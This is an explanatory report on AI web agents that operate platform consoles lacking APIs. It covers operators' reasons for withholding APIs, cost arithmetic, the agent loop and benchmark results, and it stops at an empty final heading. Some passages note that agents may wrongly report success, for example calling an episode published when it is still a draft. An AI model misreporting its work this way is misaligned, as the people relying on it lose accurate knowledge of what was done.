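# Automating Web Platforms That Offer No API: AI Agents on Human Interfaces and How Operators Respond

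## What does it mean to automate a platform that offers no API?

Automating a platform that offers no API means having software operate the web pages that the platform built for people. An API (application programming interface) is an official, documented way for one program to give instructions to another or take data from it. A web console is the set of logged-in web pages through which a person manages an account, such as a seller dashboard or a publishing studio. Many platforms offer a console but no API, or an API that can't do what the account holder wants. The account holder can then do the work by hand or have a program operate the console.

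Programs have long been able to click through websites. Web agents are a newer kind, in which an AI model reads a page and chooses clicks and keystrokes to carry out a user's instruction. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that technical weakness limited such agents until late 2025, and that the main obstacle now is whether platforms allow them access. Operators have reasons to refuse, since automated use can add load, make fraud harder to detect and bypass advertising. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, narrow the dispute to whether a person who may do something in an account by hand may choose a machine to do it instead.

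### One episode, two interfaces

Podcasting shows the difference because the companies that host podcasts have made different choices about APIs. A podcaster who hosts a show with Spotify can publish through its console, Spotify for Creators. According to Spotify's instructions, the podcaster clicks "New episode", selects an audio file, enters a title and description, fills in a section of content checks, and picks either "Now" or "Schedule" as the publishing date. These steps are designed for someone who can look at a screen and recognise a button.

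Spreaker, another host, lets a program do the same thing with one request. In the example in Spreaker's *Upload an episode*, the request contains the audio file, the title, the show's number and a token proving that the account holder has given permission. Spreaker's servers process the file and publish it immediately unless the request sets a later time. On Transistor, the program asks for an upload address, sends the file to it, creates a draft and makes a separate call to publish, so a podcaster can have software prepare drafts and leave publishing to a person.

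The two routes also differ in what the operator knows. A program that calls Transistor's API presents a key, which carries the same permissions its owner has in the dashboard, whether that person runs the podcast or is an ordinary team member. Transistor allows ten requests in ten seconds and blocks further requests for the next ten seconds. It therefore knows that a program is calling, on whose behalf, and how fast. Software that operates a console sends its clicks through the interface the operator built for people, without establishing any of these things with the operator in advance.

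### Four ways of withholding an API

The plainest case is a platform with no API at all, where every function lives in the console and nowhere else.

Other platforms offer an API that covers only some functions. Spotify's public podcast API lets outside apps search the catalogue, fetch details of shows and episodes, and manage a listener's library. Spotify's engineers noted when announcing it that the company does not offer public APIs for every feature of its apps. For example, Spotify for Creators has no official upload API, according to *Browser Automation*, a set of third-party notes on the creators' console. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap as general, with web APIs offering a far narrower range of actions than the pages themselves.

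A platform can also open an API only to approved partners. Hosting companies, for example, connect to Spotify's Distribution API for video podcasts on behalf of the creators who are their customers. Spotify's *Expanding our video ecosystem with new partners and supported platforms* (2026) lists Libsyn, Podigee, Audioboom, Audiomeans and Podspace as live in May 2026. Spotify lets each partner decide which of the API's features to support.

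Some platforms do offer an API, but it costs too much or allows too little for the person who needs it. Podigee's API limits depend on the customer's plan, according to its *API Getting Started*, whereas Buzzsprout includes API access in every plan and lets customers use it to create episodes. A limit of ten requests in ten seconds wouldn't affect a weekly show, but an agency updating hundreds of shows at once would have to queue its requests.

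One platform can combine these forms. Spotify (2026) also publishes Save to Spotify, a command-line tool built for agents that uploads an audio file as an episode with a single command. The tool is for personal listening, and access to the resulting episodes is restricted, according to TechBriefly's *Spotify launches AI podcast creation tool for developers* (2026). So a creator on Spotify may find an API for reading the catalogue, another for hosting companies, and an official agent tool for private audio, but still have no official way for their own software to publish a public episode through the console they use.

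"No API" often means that a particular account holder has no official route for performing a particular action. The reason matters to anyone looking for an alternative to automating the pages. A more expensive plan or a different host may help if access depends on price or partnership, but neither will help if the platform gives nobody API access to that function.

### Reading in public, reading behind a login, and acting

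People use the word "bot" for software that does any of three different things. It may read public pages, which anyone can load without an account. It may read pages behind a login, such as a show's download figures or a seller's messages. Or it may take actions in an account, such as publishing, sending messages, buying or changing a price. Scraping, the automated copying of data from web pages, can be done on either kind of page, but it involves no action in an account. Technical controls, contracts and the law each treat the three activities differently.

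On public pages, the operator knows little about a visitor. Browsers and other programs can identify themselves to a website with a line of text called the user-agent string. MDN's *User-Agent* gives its usual form as a product name and version followed by a comment about the system, but a program can send any text or none. A site can use a robots.txt file to state which automated visitors may fetch which pages. This convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. IETF's *RFC 9309*, the formal standard published in 2022, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that these rules are "not a form of access authorization".

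Sources disagree about how well robots.txt works. Pattison and colleagues write that most scrapers have respected it and still do. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that the big search engines respect it but that scrapers, which try to collect as much data as they can, often ignore it. This disagreement hardly matters for console automation, because robots.txt only covers fetching pages. As Marro and colleagues observe, a site owner cannot use it to say that a travel assistant may check which seats are free but may not pay without a person's approval.

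The operator has much more information and control when users must log in, because every request belongs to an account. It can ask for a password or a code, or suspend the account. It also has more reason to intervene when software takes actions rather than only reading, since a payment or a public post may be hard to reverse. An operator that tolerates automated reading of sales figures may still want a person present when somebody changes the bank details.

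Having an account also affects whether someone has agreed to a platform's terms of service, the contract it sets for its users. These terms often restrict automation; Pattison and colleagues list typical clauses such as "no bots" and "no credential sharing". Someone who reads a public page without an account may never have agreed to them, while an account holder normally accepted them at sign-up and could lose the account for breaking them.

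The legal position varies too. In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which also allows civil suits. On Pattison and colleagues' reading of the cases as of July 2026, viewing pages while logged out falls outside the act's ban on access "without authorization", though a platform may still have a contract claim. Software that enters an account raises the question of delegated access, meaning the use of an account by someone or something the account holder has authorised. A central issue in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity is whether the account holder's permission is enough or the platform must give its own. Actions also raise the question of who is responsible for a mistaken purchase or an unwanted message.

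A single task can span all these categories. An agent preparing a podcast episode might look up a guest's public biography, open the show's drafts in the console and then press "publish". Permission for the first step does not imply permission for the last.

### Five ways for software to do the work

An official API is the only method the operator has offered for automation. It comes with documentation, and operators usually take some care over the programs that depend on it. Buzzsprout, for instance, promises to improve its API with existing integrations in mind.

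An undocumented internal endpoint is an address on the operator's servers to which the platform's own web page sends requests. Outsiders can discover such endpoints by watching a browser's traffic. *Spotify for Creators API (Unofficial)* describes endpoints found this way in May 2026 and says they "may change or break without notice". Such an endpoint can look like an API to a programmer, but the operator has promised nothing about it. Lù and colleagues warn that because operators design internal endpoints to communicate with browsers, software that calls them directly can skip safeguards, such as a password prompt, that a person using the page would meet.

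A fixed browser script works through the web page itself. A programmer writes out the steps in advance (find this field, enter this text, press that button), and the program repeats them in a real browser without interpreting what the page is for. *Browser Automation* describes how a script that opens Spotify's upload page by its general address sends the episode to whichever show the account last used. If the user has several shows, the episode may go to the wrong one with no error message. Scripts also break when the operator rearranges the page.

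Robotic process automation (RPA) grew out of the same need inside companies. Early screen-scraping programs read figures from displays meant for clerks because the underlying systems offered no better way to get the data out. Blue Prism, founded in Britain in 2001, and Automation Anywhere, founded in California in 2003, turned the idea into a business. In the classic form, the tool records the steps a worker takes on an application's ordinary screens and then repeats them, often carrying data from one program to another. Banks and insurers could use it without rebuilding old systems, but the robots needed upkeep because somebody had to reconfigure them whenever a screen changed. RPA firms have since moved towards AI, and in April 2026 Blue Prism launched a platform that coordinates agents, software robots and people.

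Much of that work took place on systems a company owned or licensed, but the same tools run just as well on somebody else's platform. In *Automate podcast upload*, a thread on the forum of the automation service Make, one podcaster describes an Automation Anywhere script that uploads a recording from a folder to Spotify, although a person still has to start the script.

Unlike a script or an RPA robot, a web agent does not follow steps written beforehand. Lù and colleagues define it as a system that receives a task in ordinary language, such as "find all white shoes in size 10 and add them to my wishlist", and chooses each action based on the task, the current page and its previous actions. These actions include clicking, typing, opening an address and switching tabs. Because it chooses as it goes, an agent may cope with a redesign that would stop a script. It is also less predictable, since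 an account holder can read a script before running it but cannot review an agent's choices in advance. Lù and colleagues also describe hybrid agents, which call an API where a suitable one exists and use the page for everything else.

### The parties

The account holder is the person or business whose account the agent uses with permission. Zhang and Xu stress that the agent gains no account of its own and no powers beyond the account holder's. Delegation differs from data portability, the right to move one's data to another service, because the agent need not move any data. Delegation also goes further than the usual browser extension, which may change how a page looks but leaves the person to decide on and carry out each transaction.

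The agent provider supplies the software, whose design determines where the browsing happens. A local agent acts through a browser on the user's device, even if the AI model runs elsewhere, so requests reach the platform from the account holder's machine, often in a session the account holder has already opened. A hosted agent's browser runs on the provider's servers, so requests come from there, and the account holder has to trust the provider with a logged-in session. Some people install and run agent software themselves, in which case a platform operator with a complaint may have no company to take it to, only its own customer.

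The platform operator owns the servers, writes the terms and decides what to block. It bears some of the costs when automation fails, and it may also lose money even when automation works, for example if an agent buys the cheapest item without displaying an advertisement. Zhang and Xu argue that the same restriction can protect users and shut out a competitor, so the operator's stated reason does not establish which of the two it is doing.

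Automation also affects third parties, who usually haven't agreed to it. A podcast console holds comments from listeners, and a seller's dashboard holds customers' addresses. Messaging is the hardest case that Zhang and Xu discuss. An agent that summarises one person's conversations also reads what everyone else wrote, and a friend who receives a drafted reply may not know whether a person meant it. Automation can also take up recipients' time and attention, since an account that posts or writes at a machine's pace can fill many inboxes before its owner checks on it.

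## Why do platforms withhold APIs, and why do creators and businesses automate anyway?

Many gaps in official access are narrow. Their details help in judging operators' explanations, because a reason that fits one gap often doesn't fit another. Four examples, current as of late 2026, involve podcasts, browser extensions, books and apps.

### Four publishing consoles

Spotify for Creators still has no official upload API, but a podcaster can host an audio show elsewhere and let Spotify take episodes from the host's RSS feed, a file that podcast apps check for new episodes. For video, Spotify requires direct uploads, which its hosting partners can make through the Distribution API. Creators can also buy automation from a podcast host such as Flightcast, which on 3 November 2026 announced a service that copies a creator's existing YouTube videos to Spotify and sends new ones across automatically,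 according to Podnews' *Flightcast Launches Automated YouTube-to-Spotify Distribution* (2026).

Save to Spotify, the company's agent tool for private audio, doesn't fill the gap because users can't currently share what they save, according to Spotify's help pages. Spotify released the tool as a beta on 7 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How to save AI generated audio to Spotify with a CLI tool*.

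The Chrome Web Store, where developers publish extensions for Google's browser, has an API that can upload and publish new versions of an existing extension but can't create a listing. Google's *API Reference* tells developers to upload the first version through the dashboard. In *Publishing new extensions through API* (Cao, 2024), Oliver Dunk of Google explained that a request to the previous version of the API could create the item, but the developer would still have to fill in some details by hand. Google removed this function from the new API, which it announced in *Introducing a new Chrome Web Store API* (2025), and planned to support the old one only until 15 October 2026. The new API also added controls for managing submissions, such as cancelling one or holding an approved version for later publication.

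Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) is Amazon's self-publishing service for ebooks and printed books. The evidence that it has no upload API is mostly indirect. The Ops Desk's *KDP Publishing Automation*, a small vendor's guide, states that there is no public one. Data Dive, which makes analysis tools for Amazon sellers, tells customers that its tools don't support KDP, partly because KDP has no direct integration with Amazon's seller system. Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Amazon's announcements, lists no upload API from late May to November 2026. It does list a new desktop previewer that other software can run from a command line. An author can therefore automate some of the work of preparing a book, but has to submit it through the KDP console.

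Amazon does offer an API for submitting apps. *Step-by-step guide* (Roth, 2025) introduces the App Submission API for developers who publish apps for Fire tablets and televisions. A program opens an "edit" to hold the pending changes, adds the new app file, descriptions, screenshots and release date, then commits the edit to send everything to Amazon for validation and publication. Amazon still reviews submissions, and a person must visit the console to get credentials and the app's identification number. Roth presents the API as a way to connect submission to the automated release systems that developers already run. Amazon may see less demand of that kind from authors, but the app API shows that a company can let software submit work and still review it.

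### X and Reddit raise their prices

The best-known disputes over APIs involve platforms that already offered an API and made it expensive. Twitter, now X, gave developers free access to much of its service until 2023. That January, it cut off Tweetbot and Twitterrific, which people used instead of its own app, and changed its developer rules to ban such alternatives. In March it introduced new plans. The free plan let software publish 1,500 posts a month but read almost nothing, the Basic plan cost $100 a month, and prices for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, stopped offering automatic sharing of blog posts to Twitter.

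X doubled the Basic price to $200 in October 2024. It began testing pay-per-use pricing a year later and opened it to developers generally in early 2026. Software can still post to X through an official route, so the obstacle for a small publisher is the cost and conditions.

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for API access, and from 1 July it charged $0.24 for every 1,000 requests above its free limits. Christian Selig, the developer of Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, calculated that the app's 7 billion monthly requests would cost about $20 million a year. Apollo closed on 30 June, as did several similar apps, while a few survived by charging subscriptions. Reddit kept access free for many moderation tools and for non-commercial accessibility apps. In November 2025 it ended self-service access for new developers, who now have to apply for approval.

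### Do the operators' reasons fit the cases?

Spam control is the reason with the strongest evidence. Amazon cut its limit on new KDP titles to three a day in 2023 "in order to help protect against abuse", although it had not yet seen a spike in publishing, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*. Amazon has since lowered the limit much further. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports a limit of ten titles introduced in 2025 and a new limit of two titles per format per week from 21 September 2026. Amazon's announcement mentions only "a positive publishing experience for all authors", but Holloway attributes the limits to AI-generated books. This is plausible, given the growth in publishing. The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026) describes a working paper which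 found that new ebooks on Amazon roughly tripled, to more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. That count includes books of any quality, but such a rise would strain any review system.

Spam justifies limits and identity checks more clearly than it justifies withholding an API. A weekly limit applies whether a person or a program fills in the form, so an API with the same limit would admit no more books from any one account. Someone with many accounts is a harder problem, because an API would make each extra account easier to run. Amazon's identity checks, which The Blog Herald also reports, address that problem directly. Spotify similarly makes podcasters verify their accounts before they publish a first episode.

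Fraud control is a better reason for keeping some steps in the console. Google removed visibility changes from the Chrome Web Store API so that developers would confirm them in the dashboard. A mistaken or malicious change could expose an unfinished extension to the public or hide one that people rely on. Google also might not verify apps that request permission to change extensions, because it wants to protect users from deceptive software. Developers can still use an unverified tool on their own extensions, which Google describes as the API's main purpose. The restriction is harder on companies that want to offer such a tool to others.

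The cost of building and supporting an API also matters. Google gave a version of this reason for dropping the creation of new items from its API, saying that developers rarely used the function and had to finish the job in the dashboard anyway. But developers had little reason to use a function that did only part of the job, so we can't tell from its low use how many would have used a complete one.

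Operators don't cite legal liability in any of these announcements as the reason for withholding an API, although they have an obvious interest in limiting it. Spotify's terms, for example, forbid uploading audio that belongs to someone else, and an operator facing a complaint would want to show that the account holder accepted responsibility for the upload. But a program can send a declaration of ownership as easily as a web form can, and the account holder can approve it beforehand. Liability is a reason to require a person's confirmation at certain points, which is much less restrictive than keeping the whole process manual.

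Advertising explains Reddit's decision better than it explains why any of the publishing consoles lacks an API. Apps such as Apollo showed Reddit's posts without Reddit's advertisements, so Reddit lost some income from every reader who used them instead. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, also objected to giving valuable data to large AI companies for free. But a creator who uploads an episode gives the operator material that can attract an audience and carry advertisements, and the operator loses little if the creator never looks at the upload page.

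Income helps explain why Spotify wants video files sent directly to its servers. Spotify says direct uploads let it pay creators based on what people watch and show them audience figures immediately. Direct uploads also tie some of the benefits to Spotify. According to its payment table, video episodes earn nothing from listeners on other services, while audio episodes can earn advertising revenue there. A show that returns to audio alone loses Spotify's video advertisements and sponsorship tools.

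That looks like lock-in, which means making it hard for customers to leave, but Spotify has also opened its system in ways that a company interested only in lock-in would avoid. Creators can keep their RSS feeds and use competing hosts, and Spotify said in May 2026 that it would begin sending video from its own hosting services to Apple Podcasts that year. *Spotify Claims It Is 'Unusually Well-Positioned' for an Agentic AI Takeover* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a similar position on listeners. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, told investors that agents could become another way to reach the service without Spotify giving up its direct relationship with consumers. For example, an assistant could request a running playlist, but Spotify's systems would choose and supply the music. Spotify seems willing to admit agents as long as it controls what happens after they arrive. Whether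 such control breaks competition law depends on facts about market power that these announcements don't establish.

X is the clearest example of an operator protecting its own tools, because it banned substitutes for its app as a category rather than based on the harm they caused. This motive is harder to find at KDP, where independent reporting tools still exist even though Amazon has improved its own sales reports.

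### What account holders want from automation

Those reporting tools are the best-documented use. A self-published author may sell through several shops, each with its own dashboard. ScribeCount, a browser extension, collects sales, prices, rankings and reviews from an author's sales pages every fifteen minutes during a session and puts them in one place, according to Indie Author Magazine's *ScribeCount*. A 2024 copy of Chrome Web Store's *Book Report* listed 10,000 users for a similar extension. Chrome Web Store's *BookTrakr Button* listed 54 users for an extension that operates the KDP dashboard in the author's browser, generates the reports and sends them to the BookTrakr website.

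Authors can download some KDP reports themselves, so these tools mainly save them the work of collecting and combining the reports. In a January 2024 review, Nicholas Rossis wrote that Amazon's own reports now did much of what Book Report did, but that Book Report's interface and range of information were still worth having. Better reports can reduce the demand for automation without removing it. For example, under Amazon's audiobook changes of October 2026, authors can see subscription listening in KDP but have to look in a separate account for the Audible royalties on audiobooks made through ACX, Amazon's audiobook production service.

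Businesses also automate to make repeated uploads, the reason that most worries operators. Some publish many variations of one design, such as notebooks with different covers. A Chrome Web Store listing advertises Book Bolt Lister as a way to upload such variations in bulk. LazyMerch's *Kindle Direct Publishing*, the instructions for another tool, has users prepare their listings in a spreadsheet and warns that uploading more than 1,000 books a week will lead to suspension. Amazon's present limit has made that figure obsolete, but it still indicates the scale that some customers had in mind. The Ops Desk tells readers that even slow-selling titles can earn $50 to $300 a month each. Amazon can have trouble distinguishing a business that follows this advice from a spammer.

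Selling or publishing the same thing in several places creates a more ordinary kind of repetition, in which the creator makes one work and software handles the copies. Flightcast's customers want one video on both YouTube and Spotify, and bloggers used Automattic's sharing tool to avoid pasting each new post into Twitter.

Agencies repeat the same steps for each client, so saving even a little time on each one adds up. An agency with fifty clients may have to check fifty accounts to produce one weekly report. On OnlyFans, where creators sell subscriptions and private messages, management agencies run accounts for many creators, and their staff often write to subscribers in a creator's name. Automating these messages is harder to defend than automating reports, because subscribers may be paying for what they believe is personal attention.

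Some disabled people rely on third-party software to use a platform. Blind users were among the strongest critics of Reddit's 2023 API prices because they relied on independent apps that worked better with screen readers, which turn text into speech or braille. Reddit exempted accessibility apps, but this left users dependent on the apps that qualified. Consoles also have accessibility barriers. Amazon gave screen-reader users access to the full text in KDP's online ebook previewer only in November 2026. An agent may help someone get past such a barrier, but fixing the page helps all screen-reader users, including those who don't want to give an agent access to their account.

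People also use agents for help with a complicated console, sometimes without handing over the final action. PAI's newsletter *Using AI Browser Agents (AIBA) in Amazon Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP)* (2025) recommends asking a browser assistant about KDP's rules in ordinary language instead of searching its help pages. *OpenClaw YouTube Publisher* (zack-dev-cm, 2026) goes further, with open-source instructions for publishing a short video through a logged-in YouTube account. YouTube has an official upload API, so a missing function can't be the whole reason for automating the site. The project's stated purposes include repeating a publishing run without rebuilding the checklist from memory and keeping a record of each step, with screenshots. It had no stars on GitHub in April 2026, so it is evidence of one developer's reasons rather than of a popular practice.

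### When do errors cancel the saving?

Suppose a business has 200 listings to enter. At 4 minutes each, entering them by hand takes 13.3 hours, which costs $400 if the worker's time costs $30 an hour. An agent enters them for a $20 fee but gets 5% wrong, leaving the worker 10 to repair. At 10 minutes each, the repairs take 1 hour and 40 minutes and cost $50. Using the agent therefore costs $70 in total and saves the business $330.

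The error rate at which the saving disappears is:

(minutes by hand − minutes spent checking − fee expressed as minutes) ÷ minutes to repair an error

Each term except the last is an amount per listing. The $20 fee would pay for 40 minutes of the worker's time, or 0.2 minutes for each of the 200 listings. With no checking, the saving disappears when the error rate reaches (4 − 0.2) ÷ 10, or 38%.

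That result overstates the case for the agent because it assumes that every error produces a warning. An episode uploaded to the wrong Spotify show may produce none. Someone has to check the listings to find such mistakes, and this checking quickly becomes the larger cost.

| Checking per listing | Repair per error | Total cost at 5% errors | Error rate at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
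| None | 10 minutes | $70 | 38% |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | $170 | 28% |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | $270 | 9.3% |
| 3 minutes | 10 minutes | $370 | 8% |

A repair can easily take 30 minutes if the agent has overwritten something. Amazon's *Upload and Preview Book Content* warns KDP authors that they can't download earlier versions of their files after uploading new ones. An author without a copy of the right manuscript may have to reconstruct it.

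At Amazon's current limit on new titles, entering 200 new ebooks on KDP would take 100 weeks, however fast the agent worked. Changing the prices of 200 existing books is more realistic because the limit doesn't apply to them. The agent's error rate depends on the task and the console, so a business would need to measure it on a small batch before relying on these calculations.

A rare but serious loss can outweigh all the routine errors. Suppose the business saves $230 by using the agent, even after spending a minute checking each listing and 10 minutes repairing each error. If using the agent also brings a 1% chance of losing an account worth $23,000, the expected loss is $230, which cancels the saving.

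## How does an agent operate a web console, and how reliably?

Whether an agent saves its user money depends heavily on how often it makes mistakes. To see where these mistakes come from, suppose a podcaster asks a web agent to upload a recording to Spotify for Creators, take the title and description from a document, and schedule the episode for 6 a.m. on Friday.

### The agent loop

The agent consists mainly of an AI model, which decides what to do, and an ordinary program called the harness, which controls the browser. The model receives text and images from the harness and replies with requests, such as to click a particular button. The harness carries out each request and sends back the result. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, calls this cycle the "agent loop". Google describes much the same loop for its own models.

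The loop starts when the harness sends the model the podcaster's instruction and a list of the actions it may request. A missing action can make the task impossible before the agent has seen the page. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, for example, file uploads are off until a developer turns them on. Without them, an agent could fill in the whole form but be unable to attach the recording.

The harness then has to show the model the page. It can send a screenshot or the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's text, links and buttons that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids. In the tree, "New episode" is a labelled button with a reference number, and the model can request a click on that number. With a screenshot, the model has to give the button's position in pixels. Anthropic recommends the tree where a page has a good one, because a reference still works if the layout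 shifts slightly and text often costs less to process than an image. But the tree may omit anything the page draws as a picture, such as the waveform in an audio editor, so many agents use both.

Screenshots cause some of an agent's errors. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very high-resolution screen shrinks to about 5 pixels in a screenshot of the size Anthropic recommends for most uses. A click can easily miss a target that small. Some drop-down menus belong to the operating system and don't appear in a screenshot of the page, so the model can't see the options.

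After observing the page, the model requests one or more actions, such as clicking the title field and typing the title. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs that combine actions with loops and conditions. Such an agent works partly like a fixed script, but it writes the script during the task and can rewrite it if the script doesn't fit the page.

The harness executes the actions in order and should stop at the first failure, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. For instance, if the click on the title field failed and the harness kept going, it might type the title into the description. References can also go stale when the page changes. The harness then returns an error, and the model reads the page again.

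Finally, the agent has to check the result. A model can report success when the episode is still a draft, so OpenAI advises developers to check the outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer. The agent would open the list of scheduled episodes and compare the show, title and time with the podcaster's request. A confirmation message wouldn't be enough, because a console will accept 6 a.m. in the wrong time zone without showing an error.

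The loop ends when the model makes no further requests or the harness reaches a limit. One of OpenAI's sample programs stops after 20 model responses, which keeps a stuck agent from running up costs indefinitely.

### Where the browser runs

A local agent can use the browser where the account holder is already logged in. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, for example, is an extension that runs in the user's own browser and asks for permission to act on a site. For a hosted agent, the developer can rent a browser from a company such as Browserbase or use one that OpenAI runs. Developers can also run browsers on their own servers, which makes the agent hosted from the account holder's point of view.

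The main difference between local and hosted agents is who holds the login session. Websites usually recognise a logged-in browser by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use the account without the password. The cookie can stay on the user's device with a local agent, but with a hosted agent it is on the host's servers for at least as long as the task takes. OpenAI tells developers to set a time limit on hosted sessions and to close them even if the task fails, since a forgotten session could leave a logged-in browser running on another company's machine.

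Even when the browser runs locally, the model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the provider receives the page text or screenshots that the model needs. A screenshot of a podcast console may include listeners' comments as well as the upload form. OpenAI warns in its guide that turning off response storage does not prevent every form of data retention, and that a company hosting the browser has its own data policy. Using a hosted browser may expose the same page to two companies.

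A misdirected local agent could reach the user's email and bank accounts if it runs in their everyday browser, which may be logged in to both. OpenAI recommends a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop, which gives the agent only the logins it needs. A hosted browser is separate from the start, and it can keep working after the user closes their laptop.

The platform receives the network address of the machine that runs the browser, and for a hosted agent that machine is usually in a data centre. Where the browser runs can also matter legally, because it affects who is accessing the platform's servers.

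### Agents, scripts and API calls

An agent is flexible, but its model has to read the page repeatedly. A fixed script or an API call needs no model once a programmer has written it.

| | API call | Fixed browser script | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually the fastest, since no pages have to load | Depends on how fast pages load | Adds a wait for the model at each turn |
| Cost of each run | Any fee the platform charges | Very little | Model fees for every page it reads |
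| After a page redesign | Usually unaffected | May stop or press the wrong thing until someone repairs it | May adapt, or may misread the new page |
| Errors | Usually a specific error code | Can report a missing button, but not a valid choice that the user didn't want | Can explain a problem in words, but may wrongly report success |

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared browser use with API use on three business platforms. Four AI models attempted the same 729 tasks, such as finding and updating records, once through a browser and once by writing code that called the platforms' APIs. Automatic checks then tested whether the platform was in the requested state. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three platforms.

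| Model | Success in the browser | Success through the API | Cost per task in the browser | Cost per task through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 72.7% | $3.29 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 78.7% | $3.97 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 73.5% | $0.43 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 77.5% | $0.69 | $0.09 |

For three of the four models, using the browser made almost no difference to accuracy but cost two to six times as much. The similar accuracy is encouraging for someone whose platform has no API, provided the task is worth the money. At each model's average browser cost, 200 tasks would cost $658 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $86 with GPT-5.4, compared with $400 to enter 200 listings by hand in the earlier example.

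These success rates understate how reliably an API can do a routine job, because the models had to work out which requests to send, often by trial and error. A programmer who uploads an episode every week can write the request once, test it and reuse it without a model.

The browser was sometimes the better route. ServiceNow lets an administrator act temporarily as another user, which takes two clicks on the page. Agents using the API never managed it because the function depended on browser cookies. The server still returned success messages, so those also need checking. However, filtering a long list took some agents 30 to 50 browser actions when a few API calls would have been enough.

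Having both the browser and the API helped only a model that could choose well between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks with both and 79.1% with the API alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with both than with either one, and it overused the browser despite instructions to prefer the API for handling data.

Earlier studies found a clearer advantage for APIs. Bechard and colleagues cite *Beyond Browsing*, a 2025 study in which agents with API access outperformed agents that could only browse. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), agents that used two kinds of API or a searchable index of the sites' content scored an average of 9 points higher than agents that browsed pages on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong answers. Newer models may have closed most of the gap in accuracy, but the second study included product searches, so we can't attribute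 all of the change to the models.

### What benchmark scores leave out

The makers of the leading models now report high scores for operating computers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could fill in forms and move between web pages "often at superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026). The scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* and from Steel.dev, which collects published results.

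| Benchmark | Tasks | Leading results | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 tasks on a desktop computer | Claude Fable 5: 86.0%; best agent system: 90.2% | The benchmark's maintainers |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop tasks with several checkpoints, which allow partial credit | Claude Fable 5.1: 77.9%; GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% | The models' makers |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 live websites | Browser Use Cloud: 97.0%; GPT-5.4: 93.0% | The products' makers |

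OSWorld-Verified is the most trustworthy comparison of the three, because its maintainers run the models themselves under consistent settings, as Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* explains. Its tasks involve files, spreadsheets, creative software and settings, and people solve 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news. The leading models score higher than that. But very few of these tasks resemble running a seller's account. The result for Claude Fable 5 also comes from a single run, so we can't tell from it how consistently the model can repeat a task it has solved.

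Agents can score much lower on OSWorld 2.0 when they get no partial credit. Under the strict rule, which requires every checkpoint to pass according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*, Claude Fable 5.1's score falls from 77.9% to 41.7%. Simular Sai's falls from 73.0% to 28.25%, at $15.70 per task. The strict score usually matters more to an account holder, because an episode with the right audio and title is still a failure if it goes to the wrong show. The companies' results aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading, and OpenAI used a subset that worked offline. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, so even an agent that clicks very fast can be slow on a complicated job.

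Online-Mind2Web is closer to ordinary web use. OSU NLP, which maintains it, classes a task as easy if a person needs one to five steps and hard if they need eleven or more. An AI model usually judges whether the agent succeeded. Steel.dev warns that companies have used different judges, so a gap of a few points between two products may mean nothing. Princeton HAL's *SeeAct* reports that the best result in Princeton's own tests was only 42.33%, for GPT-5 in August 2025. Later scores are higher, and newer models and better harnesses probably explain much of the increase, but Princeton hasn't confirmed those scores. Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* notes that Princeton has stopped adding models to its leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability.

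Scores are much lower on HealthAdminBench, a test closer to office work that a Stanford laboratory built with Stanford Healthcare and another partner. The best models reached 51.9%, according to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. Health administration has its own difficulties, but the gap is a reason not to assume that an agent scoring 97% on public websites will do as well in a business console. These results predate the newest Claude models, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

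Many failures have ordinary causes. *HyWe* (2026) compared an agent that operated websites with one that relied on search. Only the search agent solved 16 of the tasks. On these, the operating agent collected wrong or incomplete information in seven cases, went in circles or gave up in five, had trouble with page controls in two, and encountered pages that failed to load in two. Its failed runs took a median of 25 steps, against 10 for the search agent's successful ones, so an unusually long run is a reason to stop and check. But the search agent failed on another 18 tasks that the operating agent solved, often because the information appeared only after some interaction with the page.

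Real consoles also have problems that a test of separate tasks can miss. The session may expire halfway through, or the platform may ask for a code from the owner's phone. A business may need the same task done correctly 200 times, on an account that already contains valuable work. Even a test on a realistic business platform can miss side effects. Bechard and colleagues' success checks, for example, tested whether the requested change existed but not whether anything else had changed. A separate audit of the agents' requests found few unintended changes, which is reassuring for simple tasks of that kind.

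### How errors compound, and what retries do

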